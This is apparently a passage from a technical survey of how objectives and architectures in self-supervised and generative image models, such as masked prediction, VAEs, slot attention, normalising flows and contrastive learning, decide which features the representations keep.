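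Hiding random patches can also make the task too easy or impossible. If most of the picture is plain background, the hidden patches largely repeat the visible ones. If a mask covers the whole of a small object, the rest of the picture may contain no information about it. Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, avoid both problems by hiding principal components instead of patches:

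1. Convert each image into its principal components, each of which describes a pattern spread over the whole picture.
2. Hide a random set of components that together account for a chosen share of the variance.
3. Turn the remaining components back into an image and give it to the encoder.
4. Train the model to predict the hidden components.

Principal components are uncorrelated, so a linear model cannot predict one from another. But they are still dependent in real images, and a nonlinear network can use this dependence to make such predictions.

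The method gave better classification accuracy than patch masking on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and three sets of medical images. Hiding about 20% of the variance was close to the best choice on all of them, whereas the best share of patches to hide varied between datasets. But Bizeul and colleagues tested only a very small network. Their loss is a squared error, so hidden components with high variance still count for more.

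### Reconstructing the input or matching latent variables

Joint-embedding methods, such as contrastive methods and DINO, have no decoder and match latent variables instead of inputs. Van Assel and colleagues used linear models of both approaches to work out when joint embedding is better than reconstruction.

In their model, the data have *k* important components and a number of irrelevant ones, all in separate directions. The augmentations add random variation to each component, and a parameter α controls how much extra variation they add to the irrelevant ones. The reconstruction model receives an augmented input and minimises the squared error against the original. The joint-embedding model minimises the squared difference between the latent variables of two augmented copies. Its latent variables must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, since otherwise it could reduce the difference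 to zero by giving every input the same latent variables.

Each model has room for *k* components. With unlimited data, if a component has variance *v* and the augmentations add variance *a* to it, the models rank components by different quantities:

- Reconstruction keeps those with the highest *v*²/(*v* + *a*).
- Joint embedding keeps those with the highest *v*/(*v* + *a*).

The reconstruction formula is the one for denoising, with augmentation in place of noise, so it favours components with high variance. The joint-embedding formula gives the share of a component's total variation that was there before augmentation, which stays the same if the component and its augmentation grow by the same factor.

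Suppose again that shape has variance 1, and that the augmentations add variance 0.25 to it. Shape then scores 1/1.25 = 0.8 under both formulas. The table shows how much variance the augmentations must add to brightness before each model selects shape over brightness.

| Variance of brightness | Needed for reconstruction | Needed for joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 0.06 |
| 9 | 92.25 | 2.25 |
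| 90 | 10,035 | 22.5 |

The joint-embedding model always needs augmentations with a quarter of the variance of brightness. The reconstruction model needs no augmentations when brightness varies little, but in the second row it needs augmentations with about ten times the variance of brightness, and in the third, over a hundred times.

The general condition compares the variance of each nuisance with a threshold η²/δ, where η² is the lowest value of *v*²/(*v* + *a*) among the important components and δ is the lowest value of *v*/(*v* + *a*). Reconstruction requires less from the augmentations if every nuisance variance is below the threshold, and joint embedding requires less if every one is above it. With a single important component, the threshold is that component's variance, so reconstruction is preferable when the nuisances vary less than the intended factor, and joint embedding when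 they vary more.

Designers rarely know how large the nuisances are. Van Assel and colleagues recommend joint embedding for most real-world data, because strong nuisances do more damage than weak ones. Their advice assumes the augmentations disturb the nuisances more than the intended structure. If the augmentations changed shape a lot and brightness hardly at all, the joint-embedding model would discard shape.

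They tested the prediction with deep networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, corrupting the images with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for an MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another joint-embedding method. With Gaussian noise, the MAE fell from 61.6% to 44.8% and DINO from 67.6% to 59.0%. BYOL used a different type of network from the other two. The results agree with the theory, though these networks differ from the linear models in many other ways.

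*VJEPA* (2026), which develops a probabilistic form of JEPA, makes a similar argument for prediction over time. It compares reconstruction to PCA, and latent prediction to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two datasets that correlate most strongly. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so even very strong noise has no effect on latent prediction if the past contains no information about it. In an experiment where a distractor varied more than the signal, the reconstruction models failed. Latent prediction does not protect against a distractor that changes slowly, because it is easy to predict.

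Reconstruction does not always do worse in such tests. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) agrees that reconstruction can devote a representation to nuisances, but its gated autoencoder, which combines reconstruction with prediction, outperformed JEPA. The paper cautions that success or failure is much harder to explain on realistic data, where the true latent variables are rarely known.

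### Handwriting, where the strokes carry the variance

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the TinyImagenet experiment on handwriting recognition and got the opposite result. They used images of single lines of handwriting from six benchmarks, two in English and one each in French, Italian, Spanish and medieval German. For each benchmark, they made one version of the images from the top principal directions and another from the bottom ones, this time matched for variance, and trained a small network to transcribe each version.

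With the top directions, the error rate approached that for complete images once the images retained more than a small share of the variance. The network got nearly everything wrong with the bottom directions, however much variance remained. Only the images reconstructed from the top directions were legible.

The small size of the datasets may exaggerate the contrast. Each image has 65,536 pixels, but the largest benchmark has only about 19,800 training lines. The bottom directions may therefore reflect quirks of the training images and describe new images badly. But this would not explain why the top directions work so well.

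Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then compared six pretraining methods, using the same type of encoder and the same unlabelled lines from the six benchmarks. Only SigLIP also learned from the transcriptions. They froze each encoder and trained two kinds of probe on it. A recurrent probe processes the latent variables in sequence and can combine information from neighbouring positions, while a linear probe processes each position separately. They also connected each encoder to a language model and trained the whole system on labelled lines. The table gives the mean character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the characters in the true text.

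| Method | Objective | Recurrent probe | Linear probe | Whole system trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Reconstruction | 5.5 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| SimMIM | Reconstruction | 8.7 | 19.0 | 8.1 |
| V-JEPA-2 | JEPA | 10.6 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| SigLIP | Contrastive, with text | 14.5 | 44.0 | 15.0 |
| I-JEPA | JEPA | 14.7 | 53.7 | 12.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | Contrastive | 19.2 | 78.3 | 8.4 |
| No pretraining | – | – | – | 5.7 |

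With frozen encoders, both reconstruction methods, the MAE and SimMIM, beat the other four methods on average. The MAE's recurrent probe had an error rate of 8.8% with a tenth of the labelled lines, compared with 10.6% for V-JEPA-2 with all of them. Switching from synthetic to real handwriting for pretraining lowered the error rates of the MAE and SimMIM by 2.9 and 3.8 points, but raised those of the other four methods by 1.7 to 5.2 points.

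In the last column, which shows results after the whole system was trained, MoCo-v3 overtook both JEPA methods, and only the MAE beat an encoder with no pretraining. SimMIM, the other reconstruction method, did worse than no pretraining, so preserving high-variance detail was not enough. The JEPA and contrastive methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to adapt JEPA to lines of text for the first time, and raised MoCo-v3's temperature on synthetic data to stop training from collapsing, without tuning it further. They ran each experiment with one random seed and one encoder size, and tested only Latin scripts.

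Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also found that, within each method, error rates were lower when the high-variance pixel directions predicted the encoder's latent variables better than the low-variance ones did. But according to the paper's appendix, these error rates come from probes trained on predictions of the latent variables made from the same high-variance directions, so we should expect some relationship. The finding also concerns differences within a method, so it can't establish why the MAE beat JEPA.

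### What reconciles the two results

Images of handwritten lines have a nearly uniform background, so they differ mainly in where the ink lies. The strokes are both the intended structure and the largest source of variance. In a photograph of a dog, the lawn and the light may account for most of the variance. Balestriero and LeCun had already found that reconstruction and classification agree well for images without a background. The handwriting result contradicts a general claim that reconstruction wastes capacity, but it fits the variance argument and the condition that Van Assel and colleagues derived, which favours reconstruction when the nuisances vary less than the intended structure.

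The best reconstruction target depends on the intended use as well as the kind of image. Peer and colleagues also worked with handwriting, but on torn fragments where the colour and texture of the parchment were strong nuisances. Their model did better when its target left out the parchment.

Transcription, unlike classification, also requires information about what is at each position. MoCo-v3's error rate was 19.2% with the recurrent probe and 78.3% with the linear one, which means that much of what it encoded about the text was hard to read from single positions. The MAE's error rate was only 11.2% with the linear probe. An objective that rewards restoring each pixel in its place may help with tasks like transcription even where variance isn't the deciding factor, but the handwriting experiments do not separate the two explanations.

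### Pixel prediction on natural photographs

Results on natural photographs also depend on the task. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Pixio, an improved masked autoencoder, on 2 billion web images. They compared it with DINOv3, a leading method that trains on latent variables, mainly on tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image. In one test, they froze the encoders and trained an added network to estimate the distance to each point in indoor scenes. Pixio's root mean squared error was 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3 and 0.465 for the original MAE. With only a linear layer added, the gap between Pixio and DINOv3 was wider, at 0.366 against 0.559.

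Pixio also did better at reconstructing scenes in 3D, and matched or beat DINOv3 at labelling each pixel by object type. It was slightly worse than DINOv3 in one test of relative depth on driving scenes (an error of 0.083 against 0.081), which Yang and colleagues attribute to fewer driving images in its training data.

Two of Pixio's changes to the original MAE affect what the loss rewards. Pixio hides blocks of 4 by 4 patches instead of single patches, because a model can often fill in a single patch by copying from its neighbours. Much larger blocks would make the content unpredictable. The team also sampled training images more often if an earlier version of the model had a high reconstruction loss on them. This reduced the number of plain product photographs. But pages of text are also hard to reconstruct, so the team needed a separate filter, based on the variety of colours, to remove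 many of them. Pixio also has a deeper decoder, which can model local detail itself, and far more training data than the original MAE, so the overall gain doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

These results do not contradict the TinyImagenet experiment, which tested object recognition. Estimating depth requires fine spatial detail that a classifier can ignore. Shading and perspective are also useful clues to distance, though they might be nuisances for a classifier. A designer who needs both kinds of information can combine the objectives. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes recent methods that add patch reconstruction to joint embedding to improve predictions for each part of an image.

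## Architectures that limit what the latent variables can hold

Hiding part of the input or reweighting errors changes which information lowers the training loss. A designer can also build the network so that some information doesn't need to, or can't, pass through the latent variables. For example, if the decoder can produce texture by itself, the encoder doesn't have to encode it.

### Leaving texture to the decoder

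An ordinary VAE decoder uses the latent variables to predict each pixel independently, so those variables have to encode any pattern that links pixels. An autoregressive decoder generates the image one pixel at a time, predicting each pixel from both the latent variables and the pixels already generated. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen et al., 2016) limits such a decoder to a small window of nearby pixels. That is enough to continue a texture, but an object's outline extends far beyond the window, so the decoder needs the latent variables to draw it.

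The argument for this design treats the VAE's loss as the length of a message. A sender describes an image by first sending its latent variables and then whatever else the decoder needs to recover the exact pixels. With an efficient code, the average length is the average of

−log *p*(*x*) + KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*|*x*)).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the image, and *p*(*z*|*x*) is the exact distribution of the latent variables for that image under the model. The encoder's distribution *q* only approximates this exact distribution, so the second term acts as a penalty for using the latent variables. If the latent variables hold no information about the image, the exact distribution is the prior, which the encoder can match, so the penalty can fall to zero.

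Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of information requires 1 extra bit. The table shows how many bits it takes to describe an image's texture and shape.

| Information | Left to the decoder | Stored in the latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 10 bits | 10 + 1 = 11 bits |
| Shape, small window | 20 bits | 5 + 1 = 6 bits |
| Shape, unlimited window | 5 bits | 5 + 1 = 6 bits |

With a small window, the decoder cannot use one side of an object to predict the other, so it needs 20 bits to describe the outline piece by piece. The shortest message therefore stores shape in the latent variables and leaves texture to the decoder. If the window is unlimited, the decoder can encode both in fewer bits without the latent variables, which stay empty.

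The second outcome is an example of posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the prior whatever the input. In the extreme form described in *λ-VAE* (2026), the latent variables share no information with the data. Researchers had usually attributed collapse to optimisation, because early in training the latent variables carry little information about the input, and removing that information eliminates the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues showed that with a strong enough decoder and an inexact encoder, collapse is the best solution even if optimisation is perfect.

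They tested the small window on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The latent variables held an average of 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits for the same model with an ordinary decoder. When the researchers encoded a digit and decoded it again, the overall shape survived but details such as stroke width sometimes changed. On a slightly different version of MNIST, adding the latent variables to the windowed decoder reduced the nats needed per image from 87.6 to 78.5 (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

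The same window worked less well on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where small patches vary in more meaningful ways. Some characters lost their identity when decoded. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a larger window left only rough shapes in the latent variables, and colour was often missing because nearby pixels predict it so well. Chen and colleagues restored the colour by giving the decoder a greyscale version of its window, which generally made the decoded objects easier to recognise. They judged these results by looking at the images rather than by training probes, so the evidence about what the latent variables held is partly impressionistic. It suggests that the designer has to know in advance the scale of the intended structure and whether it includes colour.

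### Collapse with an ordinary decoder

A VAE can also collapse without a powerful decoder. Training a decoder with squared error amounts to modeling the difference between the input and its reconstruction as random noise with a fixed variance. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived that collapse occurs when this variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the first principal direction. Their experiments with several VAE architectures agreed well with this threshold.

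In the earlier example, where brightness had variance 9 and shape had variance 1, the threshold for the noise variance is 9. If the decoder assumes noise of variance 10, the noise accounts for more variation than the data contain in any direction, and the latent variables have nothing left to explain. In a linear VAE, the same comparison applies to each direction separately, so a noise variance of 4 would leave brightness in the latent variables and remove shape. Raising β in a β-VAE has the same effect as raising the noise variance, so a designer who limits the latent variables this way loses the low-variance factors first.

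One common remedy is "free bits", which stops the KL penalty from pushing the information in each latent variable below a set minimum. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* rejects this remedy for its own model because the predictor has another strong source of information about the target, so forcing the latent variable to carry more than the predictor can use would add noise rather than structure. An autoregressive decoder also has another source, the pixels it has already generated. Chen and colleagues used free bits to make training more stable, but relied on the window to determine what the latent variables would hold.

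### Slots that compete for parts of an image

A small window separates local detail from global structure, but it still leaves all the objects in a scene mixed together in one set of latent variables. Object-centric models divide the latent variables into several vectors, called slots, and aim for one object per slot. The best-known version comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*:

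1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, including information about position.
2. The model draws a random starting value for every slot from the same distribution.
3. At each position in the grid, it scores how well the feature matches each slot, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
4. It averages the features for each slot, weighted by that slot's shares, and uses the average to update the slot.
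5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, for a total of three rounds during training.
6. The decoder draws a picture and a mask from each slot separately. The masks set how much each picture contributes to each pixel, and the loss is the squared error of the combined image.

The slots compete in step 3, because a larger share for one slot means smaller shares for the rest. If two slots score 2 and 0 at some position, a softmax converts these scores to shares of 88% and 12%. The update then moves the first slot towards the feature at that position. If its score rises to 4, its share becomes 98%. Ordinary attention makes the shares add up to 1 across positions instead, so several slots could take the same object.

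Locatello and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, excluding the background, to measure how well the resulting masks matched the true objects. A score of 0 means random grouping and 100 means a perfect match. Slot Attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, which contains rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, and 91.3 on Multi-dSprites, which has flat coloured shapes. An ordinary network that produced the same number of slots without competition scored about 60 on both, so having separate vectors was not enough to separate the objects well.

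Slot Attention didn't depend entirely on colour. It scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, though only 69.4 on white shapes against black. It could also handle more objects than it saw in training, because all slots start from the same distribution and the designer can add more.

In one of five runs on Tetrominoes, a set of simple block figures, the model cut the image into stripes instead of objects. The researchers left this run out of the average and noted that its high reconstruction error made it easy to spot. They also expected the method to struggle with complicated textures and backgrounds.

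### Why textured objects defeat the slots

In *ClevrTex*, Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) rendered scenes like those in CLEVR, but textured the objects and backgrounds with 60 materials, such as brickwork, fabric and forest floor. Slot Attention and the other leading models they tested all failed to learn good representations of these scenes, despite doing very well on plain ones.

In *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, Yang and Yang (2023) trained more than 200 models of four kinds, including Slot Attention, and none could reliably find objects in real photographs. To find out why, they measured seven properties of each dataset, including how much the colour varies within an object, how irregular its outline is and how closely it resembles the background. They then compared models on modified versions of the real datasets and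 concluded that the models' inductive biases suit the uniform objects in synthetic scenes but not the variety of real ones.

The squared-error loss may explain this. A slot can describe a plain red ball with a few numbers for its colour, shape and position, so giving each ball its own slot is an efficient way to reconstruct the scene. A patterned armchair on a patterned carpet takes far more numbers. When a slot cannot describe the pattern, the model can reduce the error mostly by matching broad areas of colour, and a rectangular block of the image may work as well for that as an object does.

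Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, found that models separated textured objects better when a single module reconstructed both shape and appearance. Changing the size of the slots' latent space was not enough. A representation's usefulness for later tasks also correlated much more strongly with segmentation quality than with reconstruction accuracy.

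### Reconstructing features in place of pixels

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps the slots but changes the reconstruction target to the features that a frozen DINO network computes from the image. These features tend to be similar throughout an object even where its colours vary, so one slot per object is again an efficient way to describe the image.

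The table shows results on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, two sets of realistic rendered scenes. "Grouping" is the adjusted Rand index without the background. "Mask fit" measures how closely the masks overlap the true objects. Both are out of 100.

| Method | MOVi-C grouping | MOVi-C mask fit | MOVi-E grouping | MOVi-E mask fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 | 45.4 | 24.3 |
| Slot Attention on pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
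| Clusters of DINO features | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

Slot Attention did no better than dividing every image into the same regular blocks. DINOSAUR grouped pixels far better, but on MOVi-C its masks fitted the objects only slightly more closely than simple clusters of DINO features did. Part of its success therefore came from structure already easy to extract from those features.

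Further experiments showed that the reconstruction target mattered more than the encoder. A model that reconstructed pixels produced stripes even with a pretrained DINO encoder, whether the encoder was frozen or trained further. A model that reconstructed features did about as well with an encoder trained from scratch as with a pretrained one. Features from a masked autoencoder, which had itself learned by reconstructing pixels, also worked as targets. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they gave a grouping score of 37.7, compared with 40.9 for DINO features.

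The decoder's strength also affected the result. A simple decoder that handles each slot separately scored 66.0 for grouping on MOVi-C. A transformer decoder, which generates the features in sequence from all the slots, scored 55.7, even though its reconstruction error was lower (0.14 against 0.24) and its masks fitted more tightly. On photographs, the transformer tended to put several related objects into one slot. A designer who chose the decoder with the lower reconstruction error would therefore get the one that is worse at separating individual objects.

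DINOSAUR also needs a fixed number of slots, and that number affects whether an object stays whole or splits into parts. In street scenes, it found the large cars in the foreground but merged small distant objects with the houses. Later slot models, reviewed in *QASA* (2026), use other decoders and training strategies. But *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still described existing slot methods as too sensitive to low-level features and not sensitive enough to shapes and contours.

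### Segmentation models and misleading backgrounds

Slots may no longer be the best way to separate objects. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot-based models with general-purpose segmentation models, which outline every object in an image without naming it. On MOVi-E, a segmentation model called HQES scored 87.2 for grouping and 63.8 for mask fit, while FT-DINOSAUR, an improved version of the slot-based DINOSAUR, scored 71.1 and 29.9. HQES was trained on about 151,000 images, none from MOVi-E.

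Segmentation models learn from example masks, so comparing them with object-centric learners means comparing supervised methods with unsupervised ones. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that object-centric learning need not be strictly unsupervised now that such models exist. The comparison is less informative for a designer whose scans or recordings are unlike anything in the segmentation datasets.

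They also tested whether separating objects helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. They cut out each object, placed it on plain grey, cropped the picture, and classified it with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. An image usually yields several cut-outs, so the method has to choose one. One version picked the cut-out for which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability. The other used no label and picked the cut-out on which an ensemble of five classifiers was least uncertain. The table shows accuracy with HQES masks, which is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

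| Benchmark | Whole image | Cut-out chosen using the true label | Cut-out chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet-D, changed backgrounds | 17.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |

The results that used the true label overestimate practical performance, because the classifier gets a new attempt with each cut-out and the most favourable one is chosen using the label. Rubinstein and colleagues used these results only to judge the quality of the masks. Without the label, the gain is still very large on ImageNet-D but small on Waterbirds, and on ImageNet-9 the method does worse than using the whole image. Masks from FT-DINOSAUR gave 83.8%, 95.2%, 84.0% and 52.4% in this setting, matching HQES on UrbanCars and doing worse on the other datasets.

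Finding the objects was therefore easier than deciding which one mattered, a question that unlabelled data cannot settle.

Researchers can also use the same cut-outs to check whether a shortcut explains a drop in accuracy. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in typical settings, such as polar bears on snow, and less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the second group. With the backgrounds removed, and the cut-outs chosen using the true label, the gap was still 8.5 points. Much of the gap may come from the second group containing harder pictures.

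### Decoders with known physics built in

For some kinds of data, the designer knows how the world produces the signal and can write that process into the decoder. Jesse Engel and colleagues did this for musical instruments in 2020 with differentiable digital signal processing (DDSP). According to *NaturalL2S* (2025), the original model contains an encoder that turns a spectrogram into latent variables, and a decoder that outputs settings for a synthesiser. The synthesiser itself is a fixed formula. For a steady note with pitch *f*, the sound at time *t* is

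Σ *a*ₖ sin(2π*kft*) + filtered noise,

where *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and *a*ₖ is the strength of the *k*th harmonic. A note at 200 Hz has harmonics at 200, 400, 600 Hz and upwards. The pitch and the strengths can change over time, and the noise supplies breath and the scrape of a bow.

*A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) explains that a synthesiser is "differentiable" if software can calculate how a small change in each setting would change the sound. Training can therefore compare the synthesiser's output with the recording and pass the error back through the synthesiser to the network. *FM Tone Transfer with Envelope Learning* (2023) notes that this biases the network towards learning to control the synthesiser. The network doesn't have to learn to make a periodic wave, because the formula already produces one.

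The model receives pitch and loudness as separate control signals, which leaves the harmonic strengths to describe timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin on the same note. This separation makes timbre transfer possible. *Real-time Timbre Remapping with Differentiable DSP* (2024) describes how a model trained on one instrument can play the pitch and loudness of another.

The formula alone does not determine a sound's pitch setting. Harmonics at 200, 400 and 600 Hz can be the first three harmonics of 200 Hz or the second, fourth and sixth harmonics of 100 Hz, with the others silent. Both settings produce the same sound, so a model that learned pitch only through reconstruction could use either. Supplying the pitch from outside removes the ambiguity. Timbre is also not fully isolated, because a microphone that weakens high frequencies changes the harmonic strengths, as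 a different instrument would.

Engel's synthesiser is built to produce a single note at a time, with overtones at whole-number multiples of its pitch. Suppose two instruments play pure tones of 200 and 300 Hz together. If the control signal sets the pitch to 200 Hz, the harmonic part of the synthesiser cannot produce the second tone. If it sets the pitch to 100 Hz, the synthesiser can produce both tones as the second and third harmonics, but the pitch setting then matches neither of them. The harmonic part also cannot reproduce a bell, whose overtones are not whole-number multiples of one pitch, and the synthesiser's filtered noise is a poor substitute for a clear ringing tone.

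A designer can build in a different formula instead. Researchers have since made differentiable versions of many other synthesisers, including frequency-modulation, wavetable and modal ones. A designer can also let a learned network finish the sound. *NaturalL2S*, which generates speech from silent video of a speaker's lips, feeds the output of a DDSP synthesiser into a neural network that produces the final audio. This lets the system make a wider range of sounds, but the more the network can change the sound, the less the synthesiser's settings need to describe the final audio.

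### Why normalising flows favour foreign images

A normalising flow is an invertible network with as many latent variables as the input has pixel values, so it cannot discard information, but its structure still determines which patterns it uses. Because it is invertible, a flow can calculate the exact probability density, or likelihood, of any image. Researchers therefore hoped to use flows to detect out-of-distribution data (inputs of a different kind from the training data) by their low likelihood.

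The opposite often happens. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained RealNVP, a standard flow, on several sets of images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage of cases in which a random image of the kind the flow was trained on has a higher likelihood than a random image of another kind. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows flows trained on features from another network instead of pixels.

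| Training images | Foreign images | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Faces (CelebA) | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.8% | – |

A flow trained on faces nearly always considers a house number more probable than a face. To explain this, Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers that make up the flow. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the rest. With *x* for the value of a pixel to be transformed, the result is

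*y* = (*x* + *t*) × *e*ˢ,

where a small network computes the shift *t* and the scale *s* from the unchanged pixels. The log-likelihood of the image increases by *s* for every transformed pixel, but falls if the final latent values are far from zero. A large *s* therefore pays off only when *x* + *t* is close to zero, which means that −*t* has to be a good prediction of the pixel.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.80 and the network predicts 0.79. The layer can multiply the difference of 0.01 by 100 and still get a latent value of only 1. Scaling by 100 adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the log-likelihood, while the latent value of 1 subtracts 1²/2 = 0.5. If the prediction were off by 0.1, the same scaling would give a latent value of 10, which would subtract 10²/2 = 50. Any image whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours therefore gets a high likelihood, whatever it depicts. Images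 of house numbers are easier to predict than faces because they contain large areas of nearly uniform colour.

In the usual design, the unchanged and transformed pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the flow can predict each transformed pixel from its close neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues instead transformed the whole top or bottom half of the image at once. But an early layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to predict the top half almost perfectly. This worked even for handwritten digits in a flow trained only on images of clothing.

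Two changes to the architecture made both routes harder:

- The researchers divided the image into quarters and transformed each quarter using only the previous one, so that information had to pass through several layers before it could help to predict the quarter it came from. Clothing then had a higher average likelihood than digits. Faces remained slightly below house numbers.
- They passed the small network's computations through a narrow bottleneck, so that it could not simply copy its input. For the flow trained on clothing, narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits without lowering that of clothing. House numbers again stayed slightly ahead of faces.

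Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow has enough capacity to separate two datasets clearly when it is trained to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other. But a flow trained this way to give faces low likelihood still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as its own training images. They also proved that for any model with a bounded density, there is another that matches its density on every training image but gives any chosen set of foreign images an arbitrarily high density. Because the two models have the same training likelihood, the choice between them depends on the architecture and training procedure.

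In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) kept likelihood training and added an attention mechanism to the flow. They report that the resulting model reliably detects outliers without training on any.

Changing the input had a larger effect than changing the coupling layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on features from EfficientNet, an image classifier, the flow trained on faces distinguished them from house numbers almost perfectly. The features had 1,792 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the raw images, so the smaller input can hardly explain the whole improvement. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 also improved, but only to 73.3%. EfficientNet had learned its features from labelled ImageNet photographs, so these flows relied indirectly on human labels to determine which differences between images mattered.

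## Augmentations and pairs in contrastive learning

Designers steer a contrastive learner mainly by choosing which inputs count as a match. When the matching inputs are two augmented copies of one photograph, the augmentations determine which features the learner can use to recognise the match and which it has to ignore.

### The InfoNCE loss

The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). InfoNCE trains a model to pick an input's partner from a set of candidates.

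SimCLR applies this to photographs. From a batch of *N* photographs, it makes two altered copies of each, and the network turns every copy *i* into a list of numbers *z*ᵢ. If copies *i* and *j* come from the same photograph, the loss for *i* is

−log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every copy in the batch except *i* itself.

- "sim" is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
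- The numerator grows as the two matched copies become more similar.
- The denominator also includes the 2*N* − 2 copies of other photographs, called negatives. It shrinks as they become less similar to copy *i*.
- The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. As it approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.
- τ is the temperature, a positive number that the designer chooses. A low temperature makes the most similar negatives count for more.

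Suppose the matched copy has similarity 0.9 and there are two negatives, with similarities 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0.2, the matched copy has a probability of 87% and the loss is 0.14. The first negative adds 7.4 times as much to the denominator as the second. At τ = 0.5, it adds 2.2 times as much.

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2021) splits the contrastive loss into two parts. One rewards similar representations for augmented copies of the same photograph, and the other rewards spreading out the representations of all the copies. Neither part specifies which features of the photographs the network should use.

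Minimising InfoNCE also maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the matched inputs, and researchers have often used the loss to estimate this quantity. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that the loss is not a valid estimator. Their corrected version estimates mutual information accurately but did not improve performance on later tasks.

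### Colour as a shortcut in SimCLR

A designer chooses augmentations to specify what the network should ignore. If the only augmentation is cropping, the network can match two crops of a photograph by anything they share. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that different crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell photographs apart. They suspected that networks used this shortcut, because a network trained with a single type of augmentation could pick out the match almost perfectly and still learn a poor representation.

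Randomly changing the colours of each copy removes the shortcut. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL and retrained SimCLR for comparison, gives the clearest figures. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified objects in ImageNet.

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Full set without colour changes | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Crops and colour changes only | 64.2% | 70.7% |
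| Crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Crops and colour changes together achieved most of the accuracy of the full set of augmentations. BYOL lost less accuracy without the colour changes, possibly because it has no negatives and so isn't trained to distinguish one photograph from another.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues also varied the strength of the colour changes. Going from an eighth of the usual strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's from 77.0% to 75.7%. A supervised network already learns from the labels which differences matter, so it has less need for the list of augmentations.

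An augmentation that suits one task may not suit another. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of the northern lights. Random colour changes somewhat improved classification but made the representation worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers left them out.

### When augmentations recover the content

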